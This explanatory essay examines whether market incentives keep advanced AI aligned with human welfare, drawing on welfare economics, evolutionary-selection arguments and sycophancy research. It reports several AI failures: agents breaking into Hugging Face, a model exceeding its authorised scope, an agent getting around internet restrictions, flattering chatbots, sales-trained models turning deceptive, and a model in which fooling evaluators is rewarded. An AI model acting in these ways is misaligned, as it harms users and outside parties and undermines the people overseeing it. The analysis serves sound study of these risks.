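# Whether market incentives keep advanced AI aligned with human welfare

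## What would it mean for markets to keep AI working for people?

In a market economy, firms stay in business by selling things that people choose to buy. Economists use the term consumer sovereignty for the idea that buyers' choices decide what firms produce. Applied to artificial intelligence (AI), the idea becomes an argument about safety. Companies spend heavily to build AI systems and recover the cost from customers, who will not keep paying for something that works against them. If that is right, the search for revenue steers AI towards whatever people want, which leaves engineers and regulators with less to do to keep it safe.

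A complication arises once AI can do much of the work that people now do for pay. Most customers get their money from that work, so a worker whom AI replaces is also a customer who has lost an income. Whether the argument survives this change depends on what exactly it claims, and it makes three claims that are easy to run together:

1. Sellers of AI need buyers' money. They have no other way to prosper, such as taking what they want by force.
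2. The buyers are people who have money, and not chiefly other machines, or a handful of owners.
3. What people buy is good for them.

The conclusion that markets keep AI serving human welfare requires all three links to hold. An AI company could depend entirely on its customers and serve them faithfully while most of the population has nothing to spend. Or everyone could have plenty to spend, but spend it on products that make them miserable. Each link also holds only to a degree, so an assessment should consider how far each one holds and what maintains it.

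### The loop from wages to spending

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people might lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without a sudden AI takeover. It illustrates the second link with a cup of coffee. Someone in a rich country can reliably buy one because of the work of farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas, most of whom do it for their own sake rather than the drinker's. The drinker can pay because they work too. The café uses its takings to pay the barista and the bean supplier, the supplier pays the farmer, and they all spend their earnings on things other workers have made. Firms make what people want because people have money to spend, which they have mainly because firms want their work.

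Only part of this spending is final demand, meaning spending on goods for their own sake or on new equipment. The drinker's coffee counts, and so does the café's new espresso machine. The café's purchase of beans is intermediate demand, because the beans go into something the café will sell, and the café would stop buying them if the drinkers stopped coming.

Kulveit and colleagues concede that this picture is simplified and that monopolies and other market imperfections also affect the coffee trade. People sometimes steer the economy on purpose, by boycotting a company, going on strike or refusing to work in an industry they dislike. But Kulveit and colleagues attribute the economy's apparent helpfulness more to steering that nobody intends, which happens because production needs people's physical and mental work at every stage. They add that the importance of this unintended steering is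 hard to see because nobody has ever lived in an economy without it.

They use two American figures to estimate the size of the loop. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces for final use. The labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, has stayed at around 60% for over a century.

The first figure still roughly holds. American consumers spent at an annual rate of $22.3 trillion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Personal Consumption Expenditures (PCEC)*, a government series republished in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database. That was 67.6% of GDP, which was $33.0 trillion according to Equibles' *Gross Domestic Product (GDP)*. The same two series give 67.4% for a year earlier. These are early estimates, and revisions could change them slightly.

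The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives a preliminary labour share of 53.0% for the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. This is not directly comparable with the 60% given by Kulveit and colleagues, which is a share of the whole economy. The Bureau's series covers nonfarm businesses, which produce about 76% of GDP, and leaves out general government, nonprofit institutions and households. FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* index tracks the same labour share over time, with 2017 set at 100. It fell from 95.3 in the third quarter of 2025 to 93.7 a year later. Since the labour share was roughly 56.5% in 2017, that is a drop of about 0.9 percentage points in a year. These figures don't show that AI caused the fall, but they make the claim that the labour share hardly moves look less secure, at least for private business.

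In that year, the labour share of business output fell and the consumer share of GDP did not. One year proves little, but it is consistent with consumer spending not depending on wages alone. Households also spend dividends, rents, pensions, public benefits and borrowed money. If wages shrink, spending can hold up for as long as these other sources fill the gap, though it may then come from different households.

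A high consumer share also doesn't mean that consumers are doing well. In FRED's *Shares of gross domestic product*, consumer spending rises from 74% of GDP in 1929 to 81.8% in 1932, near the bottom of the Great Depression, when businesses had almost stopped investing and people were spending less in total. It then drops to 62.7% in 1941 and below 54% in 1942, as the government bought huge quantities of weapons. American factories were extremely busy in 1942, though much of their output was not for households, so an economy can be very busy producing for someone other than consumers. But the 1942 economy still needed workers, and the war plants paid wages to millions of them. An economy that had another customer and didn't need workers would be new.

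### How budgets decide what gets made

The size of total consumer spending leaves open whose wants it reflects. The rule for any single good is simple. Spending on the good is the sum, over all buyers, of each buyer's budget multiplied by the share of it that the buyer devotes to that good:

spending on a good = (budget of buyer 1 × share of buyer 1) + (budget of buyer 2 × share of buyer 2) + …

Suppose there are two people. One has $90 and spends half of it on yachts and the rest on things other than food. The other has $10 and spends it all on food. Total spending is then 0.5 × $90 = $45 on yachts and 1 × $10 = $10 on food.

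If the second person gets hungrier, spending on food stays the same, because that person already spends their whole budget on food and hunger does not add to the budget. Economists call wants backed by money effective demand, and a need without money behind it has no effect on a market. If each person instead had one vote to divide among goods in the same proportions as their money, food's share would rise from a tenth to half, and yachts' share would fall from nearly half to a quarter.

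The same shares with different budgets give very different orders to producers:

| Budgets (first person, second person) | Spending on yachts | Spending on food |
|---|---|---|
| $90, $10 | $45 | $10 |
| $50, $50 | $25 | $50 |
| $100, $0 | $50 | $0 |

The shares would not really stay fixed, since somebody with $50 would probably stop spending every dollar on food. The last row could describe a case where the $10 was a wage, a machine takes over the job, and the saving goes to the first person, who owns the machine. Total spending is still $100, with slightly more of it going to yacht builders. The first link of the argument still holds, because no firm has cheated anyone and every seller still competes for customers. But the second link has failed for one of the two people, a failure that total spending doesn't show.

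Falling prices help the case for markets, because the second person's welfare depends on what their money can buy. If a meal costs $1, then $10 buys ten meals. If AI lowers the price of a meal to 10 cents, the same $10 buys a hundred, and the second person is far better off with the same tenth of all the money. A person's standard of living can therefore rise even as their share of spending falls. But a person with no money can't buy anything at a price above zero.

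### What the first welfare theorem establishes

The first welfare theorem, a precise result behind the intuition that markets serve people, holds that a competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient. A competitive equilibrium is a set of prices at which everyone buys the best bundle they can afford and supply matches demand. Pareto efficient means that no rearrangement could make one person better off without making someone else worse off. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) takes the theorem as the natural benchmark for asking what happens when AI systems enter markets as buyers and sellers.

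The proof is short, and the two people above are enough to give it. Suppose the market has settled, and a clever planner claims to have found a way of reallocating the same goods that the first person prefers and the second person likes at least as well as before. At market prices, the first person's new bundle must cost more than $90. If it cost $90 or less, the first person would have bought it already. The second person's new bundle must cost at least $10, since otherwise the second person could have bought it and had change left over for something more. Together the new bundles cost more than $100. But they contain the same goods as before, and at those prices the goods are worth exactly $100. The planner's claim is false. (When firms can also change what they produce, the proof needs one more step: they have already chosen the most profitable output at those prices.)

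Each condition of the theorem supports a step in this reasoning:

- Competition. Buyers and sellers take prices as given. A monopolist who holds back supply to raise the price blocks trades that both sides would have welcomed.
- No externalities. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone who is not party to the trade. If the yachts foul the second person's drinking water, that person's situation depends on more than the bundle the $10 bought, and the prices leave the damage out.
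- Informed buyers with settled preferences. The proof relies on the thought that people would already have bought anything better within their means. That fails if they do not know what they are buying. And if the seller can reshape their wants, there is no fixed standard by which to call one bundle better than another.

AI could make each of these conditions harder to meet, and Hadfield and Koh describe a model in which the theorem fails once machines can copy themselves undetected. Even if all the conditions held perfectly, the theorem would not show that markets keep AI working for people.

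The reason is that the proof does not depend on how the money is divided between the two people. Every step still holds if the budgets are $50 and $50, or $100 and $0, instead of $90 and $10, and the theorem does not rank these distributions. An efficient market can therefore leave people destitute even when it is working properly. With budgets of $100 and $0, the second person may starve, and the outcome is still efficient if the first person does not want to give up any food, because feeding the second would leave the first worse off.

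In the theory, a person's starting wealth includes the ability to work, valued at the wage it earns. If a machine does the same job for a tenth of the price, the worker legally keeps that ability, but it loses most of its value. The market is efficient both before and after the machine arrives.

Under the second welfare theorem, which Hadfield and Koh state alongside the first, a society can reach any efficient outcome through the market if it first redistributes what people own. Markets and a tolerable distribution are therefore compatible in principle. But someone, most obviously a government, has to carry out the redistribution, and neither theorem implies that they would. A defender of markets can cite the first theorem to argue that markets avoid waste, but needs separate support for the claim that ordinary people will still be among the customers.

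### Wanting, benefiting, and the scale of alignment

The phrase "better off" creates a difficulty for the third link. In the theorem, a person is better off with one bundle than with another only in the sense that they prefer it. By this standard, a smoker who prefers cigarettes to the money is better off with the cigarettes, even if he has tried five times to quit.

Satisfying preferences and promoting welfare are therefore different aims. They often coincide, and there is a serious case that purchases are the best available guide to welfare, because people usually know more about their own lives than any official or company does, and someone who overrules their choices may do it badly or selfishly. But the two aims differ whenever people choose based on false information, give in to a craving they would rather not have, or want something because a seller has taught them to want it. Some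 things that are good for people, such as clean air over a city, also can't be bought by any individual. And what suits the buyer may be terrible for someone else. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of human trafficking, a large industry that exists because some people will pay for it.

Much of the writing on AI uses the weaker standard. Kulveit and colleagues define alignment as the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want, individually or collectively, and set aside whether the result is ethical or just. That definition is reasonable for their purpose, since they argue that even this standard is at risk of not being met. But it isn't enough to support the claim that markets keep AI aligned with human welfare. If AI gets much better at finding out what people will pay for, the gap between what they pay for and what benefits them will matter more.

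Kulveit and colleagues also use "alignment" for both individual AI systems and whole economies, but one can be aligned without the other. An economy can serve people fairly well even when its members are looking after themselves, as the coffee trade serves coffee drinkers although hardly anyone in it is trying to. An economy can also fail people even if engineers solve the technical problem completely and every AI system does exactly what its owner intends. In the two-person economy with budgets of $100 and $0, one such system could design yachts, another could build them, and a third could keep honest accounts. None of them would deceive or disobey anyone, but they would produce no food because no one with money had ordered any. This is why Kulveit and colleagues call methods for aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions "not sufficient". A company can test whether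 its AI follows the instructions of those who pay for it, but those tests can't show who will be able to pay.

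## Why might AI that depends on customers serve them well?

If people keep their incomes and can pay for AI, the developer of a bookkeeping AI has to find out what its customers want. It will lose them to a competitor if it guesses wrong, much as a human bookkeeper loses clients by spending the day on his own causes instead of their accounts. The developer can do this without anyone first settling what is good for humanity.

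Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, says that the forces behind economic consumption seem to him to matter more than moral values in shaping the long-run future. He makes this claim in a February 2024 entry in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes* (2020), a running collection of short posts. Present spending habits support him, since households spend most of their income on housing, food, transport and other things for themselves and their families, and give away only a small part. If AI makes them much richer, most of them will probably ask it for more of these things.

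Dependence on customers is a fairly good reason to expect AI to stay under human control, since customers want systems that follow instructions, and a developer whose systems pursue other plans will struggle to sell them. It is a weaker reason to expect AI to act ethically, because obedient AI will be about as kind as the people who buy it. Barnett thinks humans have set a low ethical standard, and cites factory farming as an example.

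### Serving for pay and serving from shared values

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calls an AI aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. Barnett (2024), in *Clarifying two uses of "alignment"*, points out that an AI might try to do this for two reasons. It might share the operator's values and want the same results for their own sake. Or it might gain by trading, like an employee who cares about the wage but not the firm's product. He gives the example of an AI that wants only paperclips. A person hires it, it does the job properly, and it spends its wages on paperclips. Both sides are better off, although they have no aim in common.

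Sharing values with an AI is harder than trading with it. On the pessimistic view that Barnett describes, engineers would have to match the AI's values to the operator's almost perfectly, because a very capable system pursuing a slightly wrong goal could do enormous damage. Trade requires only that both parties gain and can make agreements. Barnett observes that strangers deal with each other on these terms all the time. Restaurant cooks make meals for customers they don't love, for example, and these exchanges seldom lead to violence.

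In a comment on Barnett's post, Steven Byrnes objects to calling the hired AI aligned. He would call it a misaligned AI that cooperates because cooperation is in its interest. He disagrees that such an AI could give people a good future, but thinks the view is reasonable to argue for. The distinction has some practical importance, because an AI that shares its operator's values has a reason to keep helping after the operator runs out of money, while the hired AI does not.

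Today's commercial systems do not fit either category well. A chatbot earns no wage and owns nothing, so the company that sells it, rather than the chatbot, gains from trade. The market gives that company a motive to build something useful but does not guarantee that it will succeed. Barnett's hired AI belongs to a possible future in which AI systems own property and sell their own labour.

### When the gains from trade run out

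In that future, an AI could stop serving someone without breaking a promise or harming anyone. Imagine that a household pays an AI $100 a month to manage its affairs, and that the computing costs $40, leaving the AI $60. If a company offers $200 for similar work, the AI can serve both by running a second copy. But if computing power is scarce, bids from companies could push the cost of running a copy from $40 to $150. The household's $100 would no longer cover it, and the service would end, much as a tenant can be priced out when rents rise.

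A second danger is that the AI takes what it wants instead of earning it. Barnett gives several reasons to expect that it won't. A takeover can fail, and each additional ally makes discovery more likely. Fighting usually uses up more resources than trading. An exceptionally able AI could get rich legally by earning high wages. AI systems would also want stable laws so they could make long-term plans, and stealing from people would weaken those laws. Finally, each generation of AI will itself become obsolete, so it has a reason not to establish a custom of robbing the old and weak.

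One commenter, Marcel D, objects that a single AI gains by stealing and barely affects the custom, so each AI may as well steal before the others do. Barnett replies that this confuses two cases, because laws against theft deal with a lone thief, while the custom keeps AI systems from deciding together to dispossess people. That answers the objection as stated, but AI systems could still adopt a custom that protects obsolete AI systems and leaves humans out. Barnett compares people in his scenario to pensioners, whom younger workers do not rob. But unlike AI systems, which do not expect to become human, younger workers expect to become pensioners themselves.

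Another commenter argues that someone with nothing valuable to offer can only hope that the powerful share their values, and points to how people treat farm animals. Barnett replies that animals cannot sign contracts and do not share our laws or culture. Hendrycks (2023) is more pessimistic in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. He expects favours between people and AI to last only as long as people can benefit the AI. He notes that people rarely cooperate with ravens, because ravens can do little for them in return.

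In Barnett's scenario, people live on capital and government welfare after AI takes over the work, so they still have money to offer as customers even though nobody needs their labour. The gains from trade would then last as long as people kept property worth trading for. The threat of enforcement would still matter. Ryan Greenblatt, commenting on the same post, thinks paying AI systems could considerably improve the odds, but mainly where safeguards give people bargaining power, for instance through a good chance of catching an AI that tries to cheat them.

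### Does competition favour selfish AI?

Barnett takes for granted that the AI systems that survive competition will be the kind that keep bargains. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, thinks competition will select for the opposite. His argument has six steps:

1. AI systems differ from one another, for instance in their goals and in the limits their users set.
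2. New systems resemble older ones, because developers adapt, copy and imitate what has worked.
3. Some systems spread faster than others.
4. Natural selection therefore acts on AI, since it needs only these three conditions and does not need genes.
5. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others.
6. The most influential AI systems will therefore tend to be selfish.

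Selfishness in this sense requires no bad intentions, just as a cuckoo needs none to lay its egg in another bird's nest. Hendrycks imagines companies that tell their AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little step-by-step direction) not to break the law, while a less scrupulous rival tells its agent only to avoid getting caught. The rival's agent has more options and will sometimes make a sale or cut a cost that the others can't, so other firms copy the rival. Meanwhile, managers drop human checks that have caught nothing for months to save money.

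A small calculation shows how quickly this could work. Suppose that half the AI systems in use are careful and half cut corners, and that in each round a careful system gives rise to one successor and a corner-cutter to 1.5. After one round the corner-cutters' share is 0.75 ÷ (0.5 + 0.75), or 60%. After ten rounds it is about 98%. The general rule is the Price equation, which Harris (2026) derives in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*:

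change in a trait's average = covariance of the trait with relative fitness + average change between parents and offspring

Fitness here is the number of successors, and relative fitness is that number divided by the average. The second term gives more weight to fitter parents. In the example, successors are exactly like their parents, so the second term is zero and the first term gives the rise of 10 percentage points.

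If buyers notice the cut corners and order less, so that each corner-cutter leaves only half a successor on average, the corner-cutters' share falls to a third after one round and to about 0.1% after ten. The equation covers both cases and doesn't determine which trait buyers reward, so step 5 is the weak point of the argument.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich argue that selection need not make AI selfish. They accept that AI meets the three conditions for evolution by selection, but dog breeding meets them too, and breeders have produced many gentle and obedient dogs by not breeding from aggressive ones. They argue that selection reliably produces selfish creatures only when it is blind, meaning that nobody chooses which ones reproduce. People choose which AI systems to train, release and withdraw. Customers take part in this selection, because their purchases help decide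 which product lines continue.

The reply is a convincing answer to the claim that selection produces selfishness by default. It doesn't show that breeding is safe, and Boudry and Friederich don't claim it does. Breeders have also produced vicious dogs on purpose, and an army could breed an AI to kill. Much therefore depends on what the breeders want and how well they can judge what they are getting.

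Boudry and Friederich cite aviation and nuclear power as evidence that competing sellers can make a dangerous technology safer. Airlines compete hard, and flying has become much safer. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988, the investigation exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements helped bankrupt the airline. Nuclear power is now among the safest energy sources per unit of energy. These cases refute the idea that competition always reduces safety, but they are weaker evidence about the effect of customers. Boudry and Friederich credit regulation, physics and engineering for part of the progress in aviation, and lawsuits did much of the damage to Pan Am. Households hardly choose their electricity by reactor design, and Boudry (2025), in a shorter version also called *The Selfish Machine*, attributes the nuclear industry's caution mainly to public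 fear of radiation.

Hendrycks describes how AI developers have repeatedly given up some transparency for performance. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that its engineers could read. AlphaZero taught itself chess and was far stronger, but its reasoning was harder to inspect. Large language models later acquired abilities that their developers had not anticipated. Hendrycks grants that companies have some economic reason to build safe systems, but thinks the demand for performance outweighs it. The loss of transparency is real, but it isn't evidence that AI is becoming more selfish. Boudry and Friederich note that farmers bred crops and animals for centuries without knowing how inheritance worked. They admit that such breeding could go wrong, as when new potato varieties turned out to be poisonous.

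### When the breeder misjudges the animal

Unlike a dog that bites, an AI might behave well in front of the people who judge it and differently elsewhere. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI that hides its selfishness to survive selection must already be selfish, so the deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. They also know of no compelling reason to expect each generation to become slightly more selfish without designers noticing and correcting it.

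The model in Harris's paper gives a partial answer, because it doesn't require AI to be selfish at the start. In the model, AI systems design their own successors, and people decide how much computing power each one gets. Harris proves that if fitness has an upper limit, and every system has at least a minimum chance of producing a line of descendants just like itself, fitness settles at the highest level the process can reach. He then supposes fooling human evaluators adds to a system's fitness on top of its real ability. In that case, selection favours both ability and deception. For example, a system that scores 8 for real usefulness and 2 for seeming more useful than it is beats an honest system that scores 8, and so does a less useful system that scores 7 for usefulness and 4 for deception.

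People control reproduction throughout Harris's model, so it describes breeding rather than evolution in the wild. Buyers are human evaluators too, and many of them can't check the work they pay for. Flattery may sell for the same reason. Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task. This works better for software, which passes or fails a test, than for legal or medical advice, whose faults may take years to appear. The model also simplifies by assuming that AI systems don't communicate with each other or adapt to how people behave. Its result shows what would follow if deception were rewarded, but doesn't measure how often it is.

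### Reproduction without supervision

Boudry and Friederich concede that if AI systems began to copy themselves without human supervision and compete for computing power and money, blind selection would take over, and the results could be as dangerous as Hendrycks fears. They call this "going feral," as domestic animals do when they escape and breed on their own.

*Evolvable AI*, a 2026 paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, argues that debates on AI safety have taken too lightly the possibility that AI could evolve. It defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution, and argues that current trends may soon produce them. It separates "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection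 arises in an open environment without that control. Viktor Müller, the lead author, told HUN-REN, the Hungarian research network, that evolving AI would be "particularly hard to control". Bacteria, for example, escape our control without any intelligence, because an antibiotic kills the vulnerable ones and leaves the resistant ones to multiply. An evolving AI could likewise become a problem long before it matched human abilities.

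Boudry responded to Müller and his colleagues in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, and reports in *What Does AI Want?* that the journal later published his commentary with a short reply from them. Both sides agree that the decisive factor is who controls reproduction, but they disagree about how close AI is to escaping human control. Boudry thinks it is further off than Müller and his colleagues suggest, but human control has weakened since he and Friederich first made their case. Harris wrote in April 2026 that AI systems already play a substantial and growing part in designing their successors. People still decide which of those designs to run.

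The market argument also depends on how a self-copying AI gets its computing power. If it paid for this entirely with fees from satisfied human customers, they would still be selecting it, even with no developer in charge. They would have less influence if it could support itself through fraud, stolen computing power, or fees from other machines. Hadfield and Koh describe a model of this kind of danger, in which undetected copying breaks the first welfare theorem.

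### Who pays, and do they leave?

Leading AI developers have had different kinds of customers, mostly consumers at OpenAI and mostly businesses at Anthropic. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told Bloomberg in October 2024 that consumer subscriptions brought in about 75% of the company's revenue. A year later, Reuters reported that businesses accounted for about 80% of Anthropic's. The industry has grown fast, so these shares may have changed considerably since then.

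Firms are in some ways better than households at selecting AI, because they can run trials, count errors and write penalties into a contract, which few households can do. But a firm selects AI that serves the firm. An insurer might pay for a system that is very good at finding grounds to reject claims, and the people whose claims it rejects are not the ones buying it. They can influence the insurer's choice only through its sales, and that influence is weak if policyholders can't compare insurers on this point or can't easily switch.

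Buyers abandon products that let them down. Hendrycks gives the example of Internet Explorer, Microsoft's web browser, which people left after it became slow, unstable and insecure, even though Microsoft had made it hard to remove and some websites worked only with it. But the switch took years, and users ran into the browser's faults every day. An AI woven into a company's operations would be harder to replace, and Hendrycks expects selection to favour systems that are hard to switch off.

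Customers don't always push towards caution. Boudry notes that companies rush to correct a chatbot that encourages suicide, but also that customers complain when a cautious one becomes boring. And a seller may lose little business over a fault that mainly hurts outsiders. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. Axios (2026), in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, cited unnamed sources for that figure, which is well above the roughly $40 billion the press had reported in August. The number is uncertain, and sales might have grown faster without the break-in, but there is no sign in it that customers left in large numbers.

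### Why did OpenAI hold back GPT-6.1 Astra?

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, its next flagship model. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope during internal safety tests. OpenAI gave up or at least postponed sales despite fierce competition, which counts against the view that competition always pushes companies to release unsafe products. Whether the decision also supports the case for markets depends on why OpenAI made it.

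Customer demand is a plausible motive. A business that gives an agent access to its files and accounts badly wants it to stay within its permissions, and OpenAI could lose many contracts after one disaster. But the public had not yet used the model, so no customer had rejected it, and the company was at most anticipating what customers would do.

Two government investigations are more direct evidence of outside pressure. Earlier that month Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in, as Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, was investigating several AI companies, according to Reuters's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Another escape by a newly released model would have been very hard to explain to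 Hawley or the commission.

OpenAI's own standards must have played some part, since the company found the fault in its own tests. It had also just paused work that customers don't see. After an agent in a training run got around internet restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI said it would pause other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models* (2026). Worry about losing subscribers does little to explain a pause in training. Either conscience or fear of liability would explain it, and the two are hard to tell apart because investigators were already at work.

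Customer demand is the explanation this evidence supports least, though demand may have contributed to the same outcome as the others. A clearer test would be a case where a model failed its safety tests while customers were eager to buy it and no investigator was watching.

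## Do buyers get what is good for them or only what they pay for?

OpenAI had already faced a milder version of that test in April 2025. Some of its expert testers felt that a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, behaved slightly oddly, but the users who tried it liked it, so OpenAI released it. Within days it was withdrawing the update because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered customers and agreed with them far too readily, which was bad for some of them.

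### How flattery got past OpenAI's tests

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's own account of its April update to ChatGPT. Late in training, OpenAI has a model write answers, scores them, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and made changes involving the model's memory of users and fresher data. Each change looked like an improvement on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

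OpenAI's standard tests showed good results, but none of the tests it required before a launch measured sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users also went well, as measured by their clicks, their preferences between answers and how much they used the model. The only warning came from expert testers' impressions, and OpenAI overruled it.

OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong. The model was flattering users, feeding their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said the problem arose because the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

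The reversal took three days, and user feedback was among the signals OpenAI was watching over the weekend, so a defender of markets can fairly cite its speed. But user approval had also helped to cause the problem, first as a training signal and then as the reason for the launch. OpenAI responded by relying on that approval less, promising to block future launches over a model's behaviour even when trials with users looked good.

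### Do people prefer the flatterer?

The April update was an extreme case, but milder flattery is common. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. It also tested them on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly, using only posts where the forum had decided they did. On average, the models took the poster's side in 51% of these cases. The forum's verdicts can be wrong, but models that reject them this often are probably not weighing the evidence. The version of GPT-4o tested dated from November 2024, months before the faulty update.

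In one experiment, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025, preprint) asked 800 people to recall a real conflict and discuss it with a chatbot. Half of the chatbots treated the person's actions as justified and half treated them as unjustified. People who got the flattering version rated themselves about 25% more in the right than the others did, and they were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. Yet they rated its answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Some called it objective or fair.

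This is good evidence that people prefer flattery to criticism, but weaker evidence that they prefer it to honest advice, because the researchers told the other chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". A chatbot that gave honest advice tactfully, without starting from that judgment, might have been more popular than either version. People who say they would use a chatbot again also may not be willing to pay for it.

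Records of actual use provide similar evidence. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the four authors worked. They looked for conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, adopt the AI's moral judgements, or act against their own values. Some users, for example, repeatedly asked for romantic messages and apparently sent them unchanged. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got more thumbs-up than average.

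But ratings fell below average where there were signs that people had already adopted the AI's judgements or acted against their own values. Some who had sent the AI's messages regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". So buyers sometimes learn, but often after they have clicked. This gives the market argument some support, because subscribers decide every month whether to keep paying, and regret has time to affect that decision. It will only do so if they connect the regret with the chatbot. Someone who has lost a friend after a quarrel may keep blaming the friend, particularly if the chatbot agrees.

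### Training AI to win customers

A flattering chatbot at least gives its customers something they enjoy. A seller can also win customers by lying to them, and *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether AI trained to compete for customers learns to lie.

El and Zou used two small open models, Qwen and Llama. In the sales task, a model read a real Amazon product description and wrote competing sales pitches. Twenty simulated customers, each a copy of GPT-4o mini with its own short biography, commented on two pitches and picked one. El and Zou then trained the model on the pitch that most customers preferred. In a second version, which they call text feedback, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. They ran the same procedure with politicians' biographies and simulated voters, and with news articles and simulated social media users. They instructed the models to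 stay truthful. After training, they used GPT-4o to check the models' messages about 1,024 new items for falsehoods and other harmful content.

These results are for text feedback. The win rate is the share of contests the trained model won against the untrained version, so 50% means no improvement.

| Task and model | Win rate after training | False or misleading messages before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
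| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Falsehoods increased in five of the six rows. The largest change was in Qwen's social media posts, where falsehoods nearly tripled. Llama's posts became more accurate.

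The sales result is less alarming than the paper's abstract makes it sound. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two numbers come from different training methods. The simpler method produced the 6.3% gain, and it raised Llama's misrepresentation by 5.7%. The 14.0% is the rise from 2.28% to 2.60% in the table, or about three more misleading pitches in a thousand. Even that rise is uncertain, because GPT-4o checked each set of pitches three times and in two of those rounds found the same rate, 2.54%, before and after training.

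El and Zou got a clearer result when they repeated the experiment with customers defined by traits such as age and income instead of biographies. Llama's misrepresentation rate rose from 2.44% to 3.58% with text feedback, and all three checks of the trained model gave higher rates than any check of the original. But in this repeat, falsehoods in the election task did not increase on average. Training for sales probably encourages some deception, though the amount depends a good deal on the model and the audience.

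The simulation's main limitation is that it ends at the sale. In one example, the trained model, either Llama or Qwen, claimed that a sports watch case was silicone, which the product description did not mention. A real buyer who received a hard plastic case could return it and write an angry review, but the simulated customers never received anything. El and Zou did show pairs of Llama's pitches to real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. This confirms that the pitches became more persuasive, but these people had no product to inspect either. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might notice invented claims and punish them.

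How much this omission matters depends on what is being sold. Returns and reviews are a strong check on the seller of a watch case. Voters who believe a false claim about a candidate may not find out for years, or at all, and can't take back their vote. People who read an invented casualty figure on social media have usually paid nothing and will probably never check it. The simulation is therefore a better guide to politics and news than to ordinary shopping.

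### When the victim is not the customer

Disappointed customers can leave, but Hugging Face did not have that option when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026 while OpenAI was developing its own product. A ChatGPT subscriber could have been entirely satisfied that month and might even benefit later from a better-tested model. The break-in is an example of an externality, a harm to someone outside the transaction, and the first welfare theorem assumes that externalities do not exist.

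An AI company can satisfy its customers while putting other companies at risk. Suppose it costs the AI company $2 million to seal off a test properly, and that without the seal there is a 10% chance of a break-in that costs another company $50 million. The expected damage is 0.1 × $50 million = $5 million, so the seal is worth its cost overall. But if the AI company pays for the seal and not for the damage, it saves $2 million by going without. Its customers have no reason to object, and they may get a lower price.

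Less dramatic products can also harm people who don't use them. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, people who talked to the flattering chatbot felt better about the quarrel but became less likely to apologize to the friend or relative on the other side, who had never used the chatbot.

### What if sellers can change what buyers want?

In all these cases, people had their own wants, and sellers met them badly or in ways that harmed others. Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, raised a more basic problem in 2026. Economists usually treat people's preferences as fairly stable and leave others to explain where they come from. Kulveit compares adults dealing with very capable AI to a five-year-old dealing with her parents. The child has real preferences, but her parents can usually change them. They may use force or trickery, but often they only have to point out a consequence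 or let her try something new. She will probably also pick up their religion and their feelings about their country. Most parents love their children, but a seller can make a sale without caring about the buyer.

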